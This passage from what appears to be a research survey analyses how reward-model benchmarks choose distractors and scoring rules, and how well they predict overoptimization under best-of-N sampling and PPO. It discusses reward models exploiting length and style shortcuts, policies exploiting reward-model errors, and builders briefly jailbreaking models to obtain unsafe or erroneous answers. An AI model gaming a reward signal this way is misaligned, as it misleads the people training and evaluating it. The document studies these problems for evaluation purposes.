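| 3, random | 3, random | averaged pairs | 0.892 | 0.711 |

The first row is the format of RewardBench's mathematics part, and its scores give almost no information about γ. The human solutions average 219 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model can pass by judging length. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b passes 95.1 percent of these items, but only 20.2 percent when the correct solution is rewritten and the wrong one stays the same. Both tests have one wrong answer per item, so the number of wrong answers can't explain the drop. The drop supports the suspicion that the model ranked high on RewardBench because it used a shortcut.

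With rewritten solutions and randomly drawn wrong answers, r² rose from 0.820 with one wrong answer to 0.915 with three and 0.936 with nine. A different random draw gave 0.819 with one and 0.914 with three, so chance in drawing the wrong answers doesn't explain the increase.

Kim and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these values, and 14 reward models is a small sample. Using the usual approximation for correlations, the rough 95 percent intervals are 0.52 to 0.94 with one distractor and 0.81 to 0.98 with nine. These overlap a lot, but both correlations come from the same 14 models, so they can be compared more precisely. Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share an outcome, gives a p-value of about 0.04 for nine distractors against one. The difference between nine and three could easily be due to chance. Most of the measurable benefit therefore comes from going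 from one distractor to three.

Two process reward models, from Skywork and Qwen, are far better than the other 12 and strongly influence any fitted line. Without them, r² falls to 0.66 with one distractor and 0.88 with nine, so the benefit of extra distractors doesn't depend on these two.

The Llama results support the same conclusion but deserve less weight. Recomputing r² from the paper's printed scores reproduces almost all of the Mistral column, but not the Llama column. For example, for averaged pairs with three correct and three wrong answers, the recomputed Llama value is 0.81, while the paper reports 0.71.

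### Why three near-copies are not three distractors

Three wrong answers from different language models give an r² of 0.915. Three versions of one wrong GPT-4o answer (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting) give only 0.214.

One problem asks for the smallest positive k that makes 240k a perfect cube, which is 900. All three versions of the GPT-4o solution give 450, because they raise the power of 2 to 2⁵, which is not a cube. A reward model that detects this mistake in one version will probably detect it in the others. The random distractors give 120, 225 and 3, each because of a different mistake, so they test the reward model in three different ways.

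The near-copies have a correlation ρ close to 1. If ρ were exactly 1, three comparisons would have a design effect of 3 and give no more information than one. Kim and colleagues also measured how different the answers were, using 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The random wrong answers scored 0.0265 and the restyled ones 0.0056.

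Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, three near-copies should do about as well as one wrong answer from a single language model. In four tests with rewritten solutions and one wrong answer per item, taken from Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek or Mixtral, r² was between 0.50 and 0.75, well above the 0.214 for three near-copies.

The GPT-4o answers may be part of the problem. GPT-4o usually solved simple problems correctly when asked for a concise solution, and the artificially wrong answers tended to be wordier. The 16 tests don't include one with just one GPT-4o distractor, which would separate the effect of the source from the effect of copying.

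### All-or-nothing scoring and averaged pairs

On items with nine random distractors, all-or-nothing scoring gives an r² of 0.936 and averaging over pairs gives 0.854. On items with three correct and three wrong answers, the values are 0.943 and 0.892. All-or-nothing scoring requires every correct answer in the second format to outscore every wrong one, so random scores would pass only 5 percent of those items.

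Averaging pairs estimates separation more precisely, but extra precision adds little here. In the test with one random distractor, the 14 models score between 43 and 89 percent, with a standard deviation of 14 points, while the standard error of each score is only about 2 points. Removing that error completely would raise r² from 0.820 to about 0.84, close to the 0.854 that averaging nine pairs achieves. The advantage of all-or-nothing scoring must therefore come from something other than precision.

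#### The highest-scored error

One possible explanation is that optimization favors the wrong answer that the reward model scores highest. If that answer outscores the correct one, all-or-nothing scoring fails the item, while averaging still gives credit for the comparisons the reward model gets right.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a policy writes a good answer 49 percent of the time, a mediocre one 49 percent of the time and a bad one 2 percent of the time. The answers' true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The bad answer scores highest because of a superficial feature.

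If distractors come from this policy's mediocre and bad answers, the good answer beats 96 percent of them, and the reward model passes about 70 percent of items with nine distractors. Best-of-64 sampling includes at least one bad answer 73 percent of the time, and a bad answer then wins. The selected answer has an average quality of about 0.54, compared with 0.74 for an answer chosen at random.

Some theory supports this account. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models that reverse the order of the best answers with ones that reverse the order of the worst, and concludes that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among highly scored answers. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the expected result of best-of-N sampling as

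V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1, u is an answer's position in the reward model's ranking (1 is the top), and Q(u) is the average true quality at that position. The weight N u^(N−1) moves toward the top as N grows. With 64 samples, half of it lies above the 99th percentile.

The same formula also shows a weakness in the explanation. Best-of-N sampling depends mostly on the answers that the reward model scores in the top 1/N, and an item with nine distractors is much less likely to include such high-scoring wrong answers than a sample of 1,024. If one wrong answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model badly overrates, the flaw appears in about 64 percent of samples of 1,024 wrong answers but in fewer than 1 percent of nine-distractor items, too few for it to have much effect under either scoring rule.

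Such failures also seem to be uncommon. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, using the sets of 32 answers from PPE, and found few failures at the top of the ranking, all in code generation. Their measure of quality among the top-ranked answers was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit on N would help.

A result in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* supports averaging over pairs. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that if a reward model makes few pairwise errors on average, best-of-N sampling achieves the best possible win rate, provided the developer chooses N well. If N is too large, the policy can still exploit errors in the reward model. The explanation could still hold, because γ covers every N up to 1,024, including values that a careful developer would avoid.

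#### A curved relationship

A curved relationship between mean pairwise accuracy and γ is a simpler explanation and fits the published scores better. r² measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so a test can rank reward models perfectly and still get a low r² if the relationship is curved. Among strong reward models, a small rise in mean pairwise accuracy goes with a large fall in γ. All-or-nothing scores also change faster among strong models, so their relationship with γ is closer to a straight line.

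As a check, each averaged score for three correct and three wrong answers can be converted to the best-of-10 score implied by the formula for normally distributed scores. The conversion uses no new information and keeps the models in the same order, but it raises r² from 0.892 to about 0.94, level with all-or-nothing scoring. Rank correlation ignores curvature, and the rank correlation with γ is 0.96 for all-or-nothing scoring and 0.95 for averaged pairs. Leaving out the two strongest models reverses the result, giving an r² of 0.91 for averaged pairs and 0.89 for all-or-nothing scoring.

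A developer choosing among these 14 models would therefore learn almost the same thing from either rule. Curvature also explains part of the benefit of extra distractors. Converting the scores with one random distractor in the same way raises r² from 0.820 to about 0.86, compared with 0.936 for nine actual distractors.

An error in the paper complicates a similar check for items with nine distractors. The scores printed for averaged pairs give an r² of 0.933, not the reported 0.854, and are too low to be averages over pairs. For example, the Oasst model beats a single random distractor 50.6 percent of the time, but its printed average over nine is 27.0 percent. That is close to the 29 percent expected by chance for reciprocal rank with ten answers, so the column probably contains reciprocal ranks. If so, reciprocal rank predicts γ about as well as all-or-nothing scoring does, even though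 it gives partial credit for near misses.

The size of the gap between two models can still depend on the scoring rule. On a video benchmark in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), R1-Reward leads MM-RLHF-Reward by 1.4 points on pairwise accuracy but by 8.2 points on picking the best answer. Skywork-VL-Reward leads R1-Reward by 6.0 points on pairwise accuracy and by 1.9 points on picking the best answer.

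To test the explanation based on the highest-scored error, a researcher could damage two copies of a good reward model in different ways. One copy would get random noise added to every score, and the other would give a large bonus to one rare kind of wrong answer. The researcher would adjust the damage until both copies had the same mean pairwise accuracy, then measure γ for each. If the highest-scored errors matter most, the copy with the bonus should have the higher γ and the lower all-or-nothing score. If the two copies have about the same γ, the explanation fails, and curvature is enough to account for the difference between the rules.

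### Ten reward models with flipped labels

In a second controlled experiment, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels reversed for each. Each model served in turn as the true standard, while the other nine were treated as imperfect reward models. This gives 90 pairs in which the true quality of every answer is known.

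The outcome is policy regret, the quality lost by optimizing a policy against an imperfect reward model instead of the true standard. Wen and colleagues estimate it from the ratio

(gain from optimizing against the imperfect model) / (gain from optimizing against the standard),

where the standard measures both gains. A ratio of 1 means no regret. They optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, using both PPO and best-of-N sampling with 1,280 answers per prompt.

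Accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different amounts of regret.

Wen and colleagues compare that spread with a simple model in which a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. They solve the model numerically, but it has a short exact solution. If a is pairwise accuracy, the share of the apparent gain that is real is

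sin²(π(a − 1/2)).

About 35 percent of the gain is real at 70 percent accuracy, and about 90 percent is real at 90 percent accuracy. Some of the reward models were far from this curve, so independent noise can't explain all the errors, even in reward models that differ only in their training labels.

#### More answers per prompt

To study the number of answers, Wen and colleagues collected five per prompt and compared several scoring rules. The standard ranks all five answers instead of marking each one correct or wrong, so these are not best-of-k items. "Accuracy" here is the average over all ten pairs of answers. The table gives rank correlations with the outcome, and the figure after ± shows how much they varied across 64 redraws of the answers.

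| Test | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers, accuracy | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Five answers, accuracy | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Five answers, quality of the top-scored one | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| Five answers, reciprocal rank | 0.650 ± 0.018 | 0.675 ± 0.022 |

Going from two answers to five raises the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.03 but cuts the variation between draws by more than half, so the extra answers mostly make the test more reliable. The scoring rule hardly matters, and rules that use only the top answer have no clear advantage over averaging over pairs. This agrees with the rank correlations in the MATH500 experiment.

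Which answers a test uses can matter more than how many. For best-of-N sampling, the original RewardBench pairs predict regret better than any of the five-answer tests, with a correlation of 0.75 compared with at most 0.68.

Using five answers per prompt instead of two also increases the total number of answers, so Wen and colleagues compared tests with the same total. Adding answers per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test grew.

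The researchers then fixed the number of human comparisons. An efficient sort of five answers takes about seven comparisons, which could instead label seven separate pairs. They simulated annotators who sometimes made mistakes, especially when two answers were close in quality. For best-of-N sampling, more answers per prompt still helped, but with a small budget the benefit faded quickly. For PPO, extra answers gave no significant advantage. In their conference slides, Wen and colleagues recommend more answers at a fixed budget but don't mention the exception for PPO.

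The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so they are far from independent. All ten share a base model and differ only in how many labels the researchers flipped at random. Reward models in ordinary use may have more systematic flaws, such as a preference for long answers, and extra wrong answers might reveal those more readily. The PPO results also seem unstable. An appendix experiment with the same reward models and no KL penalty gives a rank correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment, a difference several times larger than the gain from three extra wrong answers.

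### Best-of-N sampling and PPO favor different tests

Wen and colleagues also varied the quality of the answers in each pair. They ranked the answers to each prompt by true quality, divided them into groups, and built tests that drew the better answer from one group and the worse answer from another. The most predictive tests paired middling answers with poor ones for best-of-N sampling, and very good answers with middling ones for PPO.

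Their explanation is that PPO changes the policy until it writes mostly good answers, and the reward model then has to distinguish good answers from slightly worse ones. In best-of-N sampling, it mainly has to avoid the poor answers. This is plausible but probably incomplete, since picking one answer from 1,280 is also strong optimization. The result suggests that distractors in a test for PPO should be decent answers, because a reward model's ability to reject terrible ones is a weaker predictor of how training will go. This doesn't apply directly to mathematics items whose answers are only right or wrong.

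Theory also gives a reason to expect accuracy to matter differently in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, the same model can do worse than a less accurate one, because training also depends on the sizes of the scores. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that some ranking errors are harmless or even helpful during training, while ordinary accuracy counts them all equally. Measures that weight each error by its harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

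In the MATH500 experiment, Kim and colleagues report that one test predicts PPO results with an r² above 0.83, while another that predicts γ better reaches only 0.74 for PPO. The printed scores for the Mistral policy reproduce both values, which come from the two scoring rules for items with three correct and three wrong answers. Averaging over pairs predicts PPO results better, although all-or-nothing scoring is the better predictor of γ. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's need for a steady learning signal. They conclude that benchmark builders should use γ as a guide but not try to maximize the correlation with it.

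Curvature can explain this reversal too. Best-of-64 sampling solves 46.0 percent of the problems with Internlm2-7b-reward and 56.2 percent with the Skywork process reward model. After PPO, the policy solves 29.4 percent with either one. All-or-nothing scores differ widely among the strong reward models, as best-of-N results do, while scores averaged over pairs are close together, as PPO results are. Both scoring rules have the same rank correlation with PPO performance, about 0.92.

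The PPO evidence is also limited. Only ten of the 14 reward models went through PPO with the Mistral policy and nine with the Llama policy. With the Mistral policy, the final scores range only from 26.0 to 30.2 percent. A score of 28 percent on 500 problems has a standard error of 2 points, so much of the difference between reward models may be due to chance. Every model was tested on the same problems, which reduces the error in comparisons between them by an unknown amount.

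Simple accuracy also did better with another training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, then had people vote on the trained models' answers. Accuracy on pairs predicted the votes better than measures based on picking the best of 32 answers. The researchers caution that those measures may be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimization, such as PPO.

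Neither experiment shows whether its findings hold in other settings. Kim and colleagues also tried their approach on code and safety, using three correct and three wrong answers from various language models and averaging over the pairs. For code, it predicted best-of-16 results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. For safety, the rank correlation was above 0.6, but r² was not significant. These trials support drawing answers from many language models, but they didn't vary the number of wrong answers or the scoring rule. The evidence on those two choices comes from mathematics and from reward models trained with artificially flipped labels.

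## Where the wrong answers come from

ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scores the correct solution above the wrong one in 98.7 percent of RewardBench's pairs of competition mathematics solutions. On the ten-answer items that RewardMATH builds from the same set of problems, it scores the correct answer highest in only 20.5 percent. *AceMath* reports both figures. If each of the nine wrong answers were as easy to beat as the one in RewardBench, then by the counting argument the model would fail at most 9 × 1.3, or about 12 percent, of the items. It fails 79.5 percent, so most of the drop must come from a change in the answers themselves.

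Test builders get wrong answers in five main ways. They sample ordinary answers from language models and keep the ones with mistakes, tell a model to make mistakes, have a model answer a slightly different question, rewrite a wrong answer in another style, or draw at random from a large pool of labeled answers.

### How RewardBench 2 obtained its distractors

Malik and colleagues used a different method for each domain. The table leaves out the ties domain, whose items they wrote by hand with help from AI models. The last column shows the median score of the 21 leading models they list.

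| Domain | Source of the wrong answers | Check | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Ordinary answers, and answers from models told to make subtle errors | Two language models had to agree | 76.2 |
| Precise instructions | Ordinary answers, one model per item | A program, then people | 45.0 |
| Mathematics | Ordinary answers from a pool of eight models | Majority vote, then people | 70.5 |
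| Safety | Answers from a pool of 12 models, some after a jailbreak | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then people | 92.2 |
| Focus | Answers to altered prompts | People checked the method, not every item | 94.2 |

The two domains whose wrong answers are all ordinary mistakes have the lowest medians. The domains also differ in subject, so the table can't show that the source of the wrong answers causes the lower medians.

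For mathematics, each of the eight models answered every problem five times. The most common final answer served as the reference. A small language model compared each solution with this reference, because exact matching fails when answers differ in rounding or units. The builders then picked one correct and three wrong solutions and checked every item by hand.

Wrong answers from several models can still share a mistake. In one published example, the question is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The final answer in all three distractors is "obtuse", which would require an angle above 90°. Like restyled copies of one answer, they test for a single mistake, so the item is close to one with only one wrong answer. Requiring three different final answers would prevent this.

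Safety items have a similar weakness. The prompts come from CoCoNot, an existing test of when a model should refuse. Most recent models refuse when they should, so to get wrong answers Malik and colleagues used a wide pool of models, including one chosen for its low safety, and jailbroke some with system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation). In their example, a user wants to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the item has one refusal and three sets of instructions. A reward model that favors refusing this request will score the refusal above all three, so the second and third wrong answers probably do little except lower the score expected from random guessing.

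In items that test focus, the wrong answers might be good answers to a different question. A language model slightly rewrites the user's prompt, and the answers to the rewritten versions become the wrong answers. In one example, a user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong answers discuss its effect on international relations, its environmental impact and the shift in American public opinion.

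A reward model's scores on these items depend heavily on its training data. With Tulu 3 8B SFT as the base model, switching the preference data from Tulu to Skywork raised the best focus score from 71.3 to 93.7 and lowered factuality from 74.3 to 62.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 80.5 on focus, well below several reward models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although it beats all of them on mathematics. Perhaps the smaller models have learned to notice off-topic answers. They may also have learned some cue that separates answers to rewritten prompts from answers to the original, and nobody checked the items one by one for such cues.

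### Natural errors and induced errors

Malik and colleagues directly compared sources of wrong answers only in the factuality domain. Nine language models answered each prompt both normally and under a system prompt that told them to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Malik and colleagues then grouped the answers into items of four, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which answer in each item was most accurate, and discarded the items on which it disagreed with GPT-4o, which were about 30 percent of the total.

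This procedure kept only items where Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the labeled answer. Yet the same model scores only 73.3 percent on factuality in the published results. A different prompt or variation between runs could explain the gap. Either way, one round of agreement between two language models is weaker evidence for a label than it might seem.

The test compared three sources of distractors: only natural errors, only induced errors, and a mixture. Within these settings, the builders also compared drawing the four answers at random from the pool with taking all four from the same model. Items with only natural errors were the hardest. Taking all four answers from one model made no clear difference to difficulty, and scores under the different ways of combining answers had correlations above 0.85. Malik and colleagues settled on random draws and a mixture of 213 natural and 269 induced cases,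 because natural errors alone would have left too few items. (These add up to 482, seven more than the published size of the domain.)

Reward models may be good at noticing errors that a model was told to make, since that model may exaggerate them. For example, one wrong answer about cricket invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes.

Two other explanations are possible, though. Natural errors are available only for prompts that models sometimes get wrong, so the natural-only items may have harder prompts. A fair test would use the same prompts for both kinds of error. The judges may also be more likely to mislabel an answer with no deliberate error in it. Some "natural errors" would then be correct answers, and a good reward model would lose points on them.

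The test also always used three distractors, so it can't show whether a third natural error adds more difficulty than a third induced one. It can't show whether the result holds for mathematics or instructions either.

Research on AI peer review suggests the same. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model planted contradictions in scientific papers, and every review system tested did worse on real mistakes than on the planted ones. But the real mistakes came from a separate test, so the two sets differed in material as well as in the origin of the errors.

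An advantage of induced errors is that the builder knows what is wrong. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on proofs written in a formal language. In one example, the correct proof combines a < b and b < c to show that a < c, and the wrong version swaps the two facts. A proof checker rejects the wrong version, which confirms its label. However, a language model might not make that mistake on its own.

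Frick and colleagues' main objection to forced errors is that altering a good answer or its prompt determines what the errors look like, while a reward model in use has to catch the mistakes a policy makes. Their argument is strongest for a developer who knows which policy the reward model will score. Natural errors from one kind of writer may not represent those from another. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) finds that language models are substantially worse at judging real students' mathematical reasoning than synthetic solutions.

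### One writer or several

A good answer to an instruction item must both respond well and satisfy the constraint. If a weak model satisfies the constraint and a strong model misses it, people may reasonably disagree about which answer is better. Malik and colleagues therefore took all four answers in each of these items from the same model, which keeps their general quality roughly equal. They also removed the strictest constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because following them spoiled the answers.

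Using several models to write the answers creates another problem, because better models write more of the correct answers and worse models write more of the wrong ones. Suppose a strong model is wrong 20 percent of the time and a weak one 60 percent, and the builder draws from their combined answers. The strong model would then have written two thirds of the correct answers but only a quarter of the wrong ones. A reward model that chose answers based only on the strong model's style would score 71 percent on pairs and 49 percent on best-of-4 items. Adding distractors from the same pool doesn't remove this shortcut.

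Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench partly to avoid this. GPT-4o wrote most of its correct and wrong answers, and their lengths match closely. Formatted mathematics solutions average 720 tokens whether they are correct or wrong. For harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusals, but a model without safety training wrote the harmful answers.

PPE also takes all the answers to a prompt from one model. This removes differences between models, but the model's wrong answers may still be longer or shorter than its correct ones. PPE's results include a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which appears to judge answers by length alone. On pairs of correct and wrong answers it averages 46 percent, slightly worse than guessing, so length is a weak clue overall. On programming tasks it scores 31 percent, so choosing the shorter program would be right more than two thirds of the time.

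#### Reward models and their relatives

The argument for using answers from several language models is that it makes comparisons between reward models fairer, since a reward model may favor text by the language model it was built from or by that model's relatives. Malik and colleagues tested this on 977 prompts, each with answers from eight language models. Because reward models score on different scales, the researchers converted each one's scores into ranks within a prompt and averaged 1/rank for each language model. They then compared reward models based on the Tulu, Llama and Qwen families.

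The test doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. If Qwen writes better answers, every reward model should rank them higher, so only a difference between Qwen-based reward models and the others indicates favoritism. Each group of reward models ranked its own family's answers somewhat higher than the other groups did. The difference was statistically significant and remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. Training on Tulu's preference data, which includes answers by Tulu models, also increased the preference for Tulu's answers.

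Malik and colleagues describe the preference as slight, and average ranks don't show how many points it adds to or takes from a benchmark score. Its effect also depends on the number of distractors. The factuality pool has nine writers, two of them Qwen models. If all nine were equally likely to write any answer, the correct answer would come from a Qwen model in 22 percent of items. The distractor in a pair item would come from one equally often, but a best-of-4 item would have at least one Qwen distractor 53 percent of the time. In best-of-4 items, favoritism would therefore have more chances to lower a Qwen-based reward model's score than to raise it. Reward models based on Gemma have no models from their own family in this pool.

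The correlations above 0.85 in the factuality test don't rule out such unfairness, although Malik and colleagues take them as reassurance. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 7 points across reward models, and one way of choosing writers gives a random third of the reward models 3 extra points. The scores with and without those extra points would still have a correlation of 0.98.

Findings from other studies differ on how much of a base model's preferences survive reward training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that Llama-based reward models favor words related to agency and Gemma-based ones favor words related to communion, and it traces both tendencies to the original language models. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) studies a different bias, triggered by a phrase at the start of the text. In that study, the base models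 had distinct preferences, but the reward models became very similar after training. The two findings are compatible if training overwrites some preferences and keeps others.

Results for judges are mixed as well. Studies surveyed in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that judges favored their own model family by 3 to 12 points. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on their own text and found that eight favored it, nine marked it down and three showed no clear bias. A builder therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting the same amount for every judge. Using answers from many families limits the effect of bias for or against any one of them, and publishing the source of each answer would let others measure the bias that remains.

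### Prompts that drop out

A best-of-4 item made of natural errors needs three wrong answers to the same prompt. This changes which prompts get into the benchmark. Suppose a builder samples eight answers, and each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least three wrong answers is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − 8p(1 − p)⁷ − 28p²(1 − p)⁶.

For p = 10 percent, the probability is 1 − 0.430 − 0.383 − 0.149, or 3.8 percent. For p = 50 percent, it is 85.5 percent. The item also needs a correct answer, which matters mainly for very hard prompts. The table accounts for both requirements.

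| Chance that an answer is wrong | Prompt can supply a pair item | Prompt can supply a best-of-4 item |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.0% | 3.8% |
| 30% | 94.2% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 85.2% |
| 70% | 94.2% | 93.1% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 57.0% |

A pair item needs one correct and one wrong answer, which excludes very easy and very hard prompts equally. A best-of-4 item needs three wrong answers, which excludes far more of the easy prompts. If half the original prompts had an error rate of 10 percent and the other half had a rate of 50 percent, the easier half would make up 36 percent of the pair items but only 4 percent of the best-of-4 items.

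Problems that language models often get wrong are probably harder for reward models to judge too, since reward models are built from similar models. Some of the drop in scores from pairs to best-of-4 items may therefore come from harder prompts. A builder can isolate the effect of format by selecting prompts with three wrong answers and making both kinds of item from them.

Collecting more answers per prompt weakens the selection against easy prompts. Malik and colleagues collected 40 samples for each mathematics problem. With that many, a prompt with a 10 percent error rate yields at least three wrong answers 78 percent of the time, but the nine needed for a ten-answer item only 1.6 percent of the time. These figures assume that every sample for a prompt has the same error rate. If one weak model in the pool makes most of the mistakes, easy prompts are kept more often, but that model writes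 most of their wrong answers.

Majority voting also removes some very hard problems. If most of the models make the same mistake, the reference answer is wrong, and the manual check should catch it. The remaining problems are ones the models get wrong fairly often, but without most of them making the same mistake.

Even one wrong answer can be hard to find. For the code items in RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues started with 984 prompts, sampled several GPT-4o answers to each, and dropped any prompt without both a correct and a wrong answer, which left 228. As language models improve, builders who sample from the newest ones will be left with fewer and harder prompts. Asking a model for a wrong answer avoids this selection, because it can write one for almost any prompt.

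### Fixed distractors and fresh draws

RewardBench 2 gives every reward model the same four answers to a prompt. AceMath-RewardBench, the mathematics benchmark in *AceMath*, instead draws eight answers at random from a problem's pool of 64 and repeats the draw many times. Eight models each wrote eight of the 64 answers. Six specialize in mathematics (four from the Qwen family, plus DeepSeek-Math and Mathstral), and two are Llama models.

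Averaging over 100 random seeds removes most of the error from random draws. On 500 problems, at most about 0.2 points of that error remain if the draws are independent across problems. The error from having only 500 problems can be nearly ten times larger, and more draws don't reduce it.

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a fixed score, so a tester can skip the random draws. If no scores tie, the answer that ranks r-th among the 64 is the highest scorer in a draw of eight with probability

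(number of ways to choose 7 from 64 − r) / (number of ways to choose 8 from 64).

The probability is 12.5 percent for the top answer and 11.1 percent for the next. The sum of these probabilities over the correct answers is the exact expected score for the problem.

Fresh draws resemble best-of-N sampling because the pool contains answers in roughly the proportions in which the models produce them. But the number of correct answers varies from draw to draw. If 32 of the 64 answers are correct, 2.4 percent of draws contain exactly one correct answer, and random scoring picks a correct answer half the time. If eight are correct, 42 percent of draws contain exactly one, and 32 percent contain none. Random scoring then picks a correct answer 12.5 percent of the time, as on a best-of-8 item, but no reward model could succeed on the nearly one-third of draws that have no correct answer.

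*AceMath* reports how often a draw contains a correct answer, which allows a partial correction. Internlm2-7b-reward scores 95.3 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 36.3 percent on Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate problems. A perfect selector would score 98.9 percent on GSM8K and 56.2 percent on Minerva Math, because those are the shares of draws that contain a correct answer. On those draws alone, the reward model succeeds 96 and 65 percent of the time, which reduces the gap between the two sets from 59 points to 32. Some of the remaining gap may be because GSM8K draws contain more correct answers.

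The pool also allows a comparison between reward models and majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. With eight samples, voting averages 65.0 percent over the seven sets of problems, compared with 62.5 for Internlm2-7b-reward and 62.8 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. A best-of-4 item doesn't allow this comparison because its single correct answer can never be in the majority.

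PPE keeps all the answers in each pool of 32. Its prompts come from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. Frick and colleagues used four models to write the answers, one each from Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

The filter on the share of correct answers keeps a prompt only if between 4 and 28 of its 32 answers are correct, with some exceptions for small tests. It removes easy and hard prompts symmetrically, whereas a rule that only requires three wrong answers removes just the easy ones. The filter also guards against lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question, a model may pick the right letter after nonsensical reasoning, and an automatic check would label that answer correct. If only two of 32 answers are right, both may be guesses.

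Smaller items can be drawn from pools of this kind. Almost every PPE pool has enough wrong answers for a best-of-4 item, and Frick and colleagues drew five pairs from each pool for judges, which can't easily compare 32 answers at once. But scores on whole pools are hard to compare across tests or source models, because the share of correct answers varies. Two reward models can still be compared if both score the same pools.

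Fixed items all have the same chance baseline and can always be passed, so a point of score represents the same number of items everywhere in a domain. But a reward model's result on a prompt depends on which three wrong answers the builder happened to pick. Publishing a large labeled pool along with a fixed selection from it would keep scoring uniform and let others test the model against more wrong answers.

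### RM-Bench's style grid

RM-Bench starts with one correct and one wrong answer to a prompt and varies how they are written, rather than collecting several different errors. For its chat items, Liu and colleagues used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own answers, and people checked that the errors were there. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o until it produced both a correct and a wrong answer.

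GPT-4o's usual answers are detailed and use Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. The researchers had it remove the formatting to make a plain detailed version, and then summarize that to make a concise one. With three versions of each answer, a prompt gives nine comparisons:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
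| **Correct answer concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct answer detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct answer detailed and formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

A comparison is easy if the correct answer is more elaborate in style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer is more elaborate. Each difficulty level has three comparisons.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
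|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

The first Skywork model had the highest average in the original 2024 results, yet it does worse than guessing on hard comparisons. The formula for normally distributed scores roughly estimates the strength of its bias. Its normal accuracy corresponds to a separation of 0.94 between correct and wrong answers, and a difference in style shifts this by about 0.93, so an elaborate style raises an answer's score about as much as being correct does.

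For the newer Skywork model, whose scores appear in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the separation is about 1.5 and the effect of style is about 0.6. It is better at recognizing correct answers and less affected by their presentation. Average scores have since risen further, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B reaching 92.8 in *Skill-RM*, compared with 70.1 for the best model in 2024.

The labels "easy" and "hard" are based on the assumption that a reward model prefers long, formatted answers. SOLAR seems to prefer concise ones, so it does best on the comparisons labeled hard. A high score on hard comparisons therefore doesn't prove good judgment by itself, and the gap between the easy and hard scores matters too.

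*Patterning in Practice* shows why all three numbers are useful. Its method for reducing bias raised a reward model's hard accuracy from 42.4 to 52.6 percent, but lowered easy accuracy from 87.6 to 82.0 and barely changed normal accuracy, which went from 70.6 to 71.2. The method mostly weakened the model's preference for elaborate answers and did little to help it tell correct answers from wrong ones of the same style.

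The nine comparisons for a prompt share the same underlying mistake, so they are far from independent. *RM-OPD* (2026) counts 10,782 RM-Bench samples in mathematics, code and safety, but they come from 1,198 prompts, and error bars should be based on the number of prompts. The grid is useful for diagnosing a bias toward style, but restyled copies make poor distractors for best-of-k items because they predicted overoptimization only weakly in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

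## Equal scores, several correct answers and language models as judges

An ordinary reward model returns a number with many decimals, so two different answers almost never get the same score. A language model used as a judge often gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues found that judges tend to give several of the four answers in an item the same score, so the tester needs a rule for ties.

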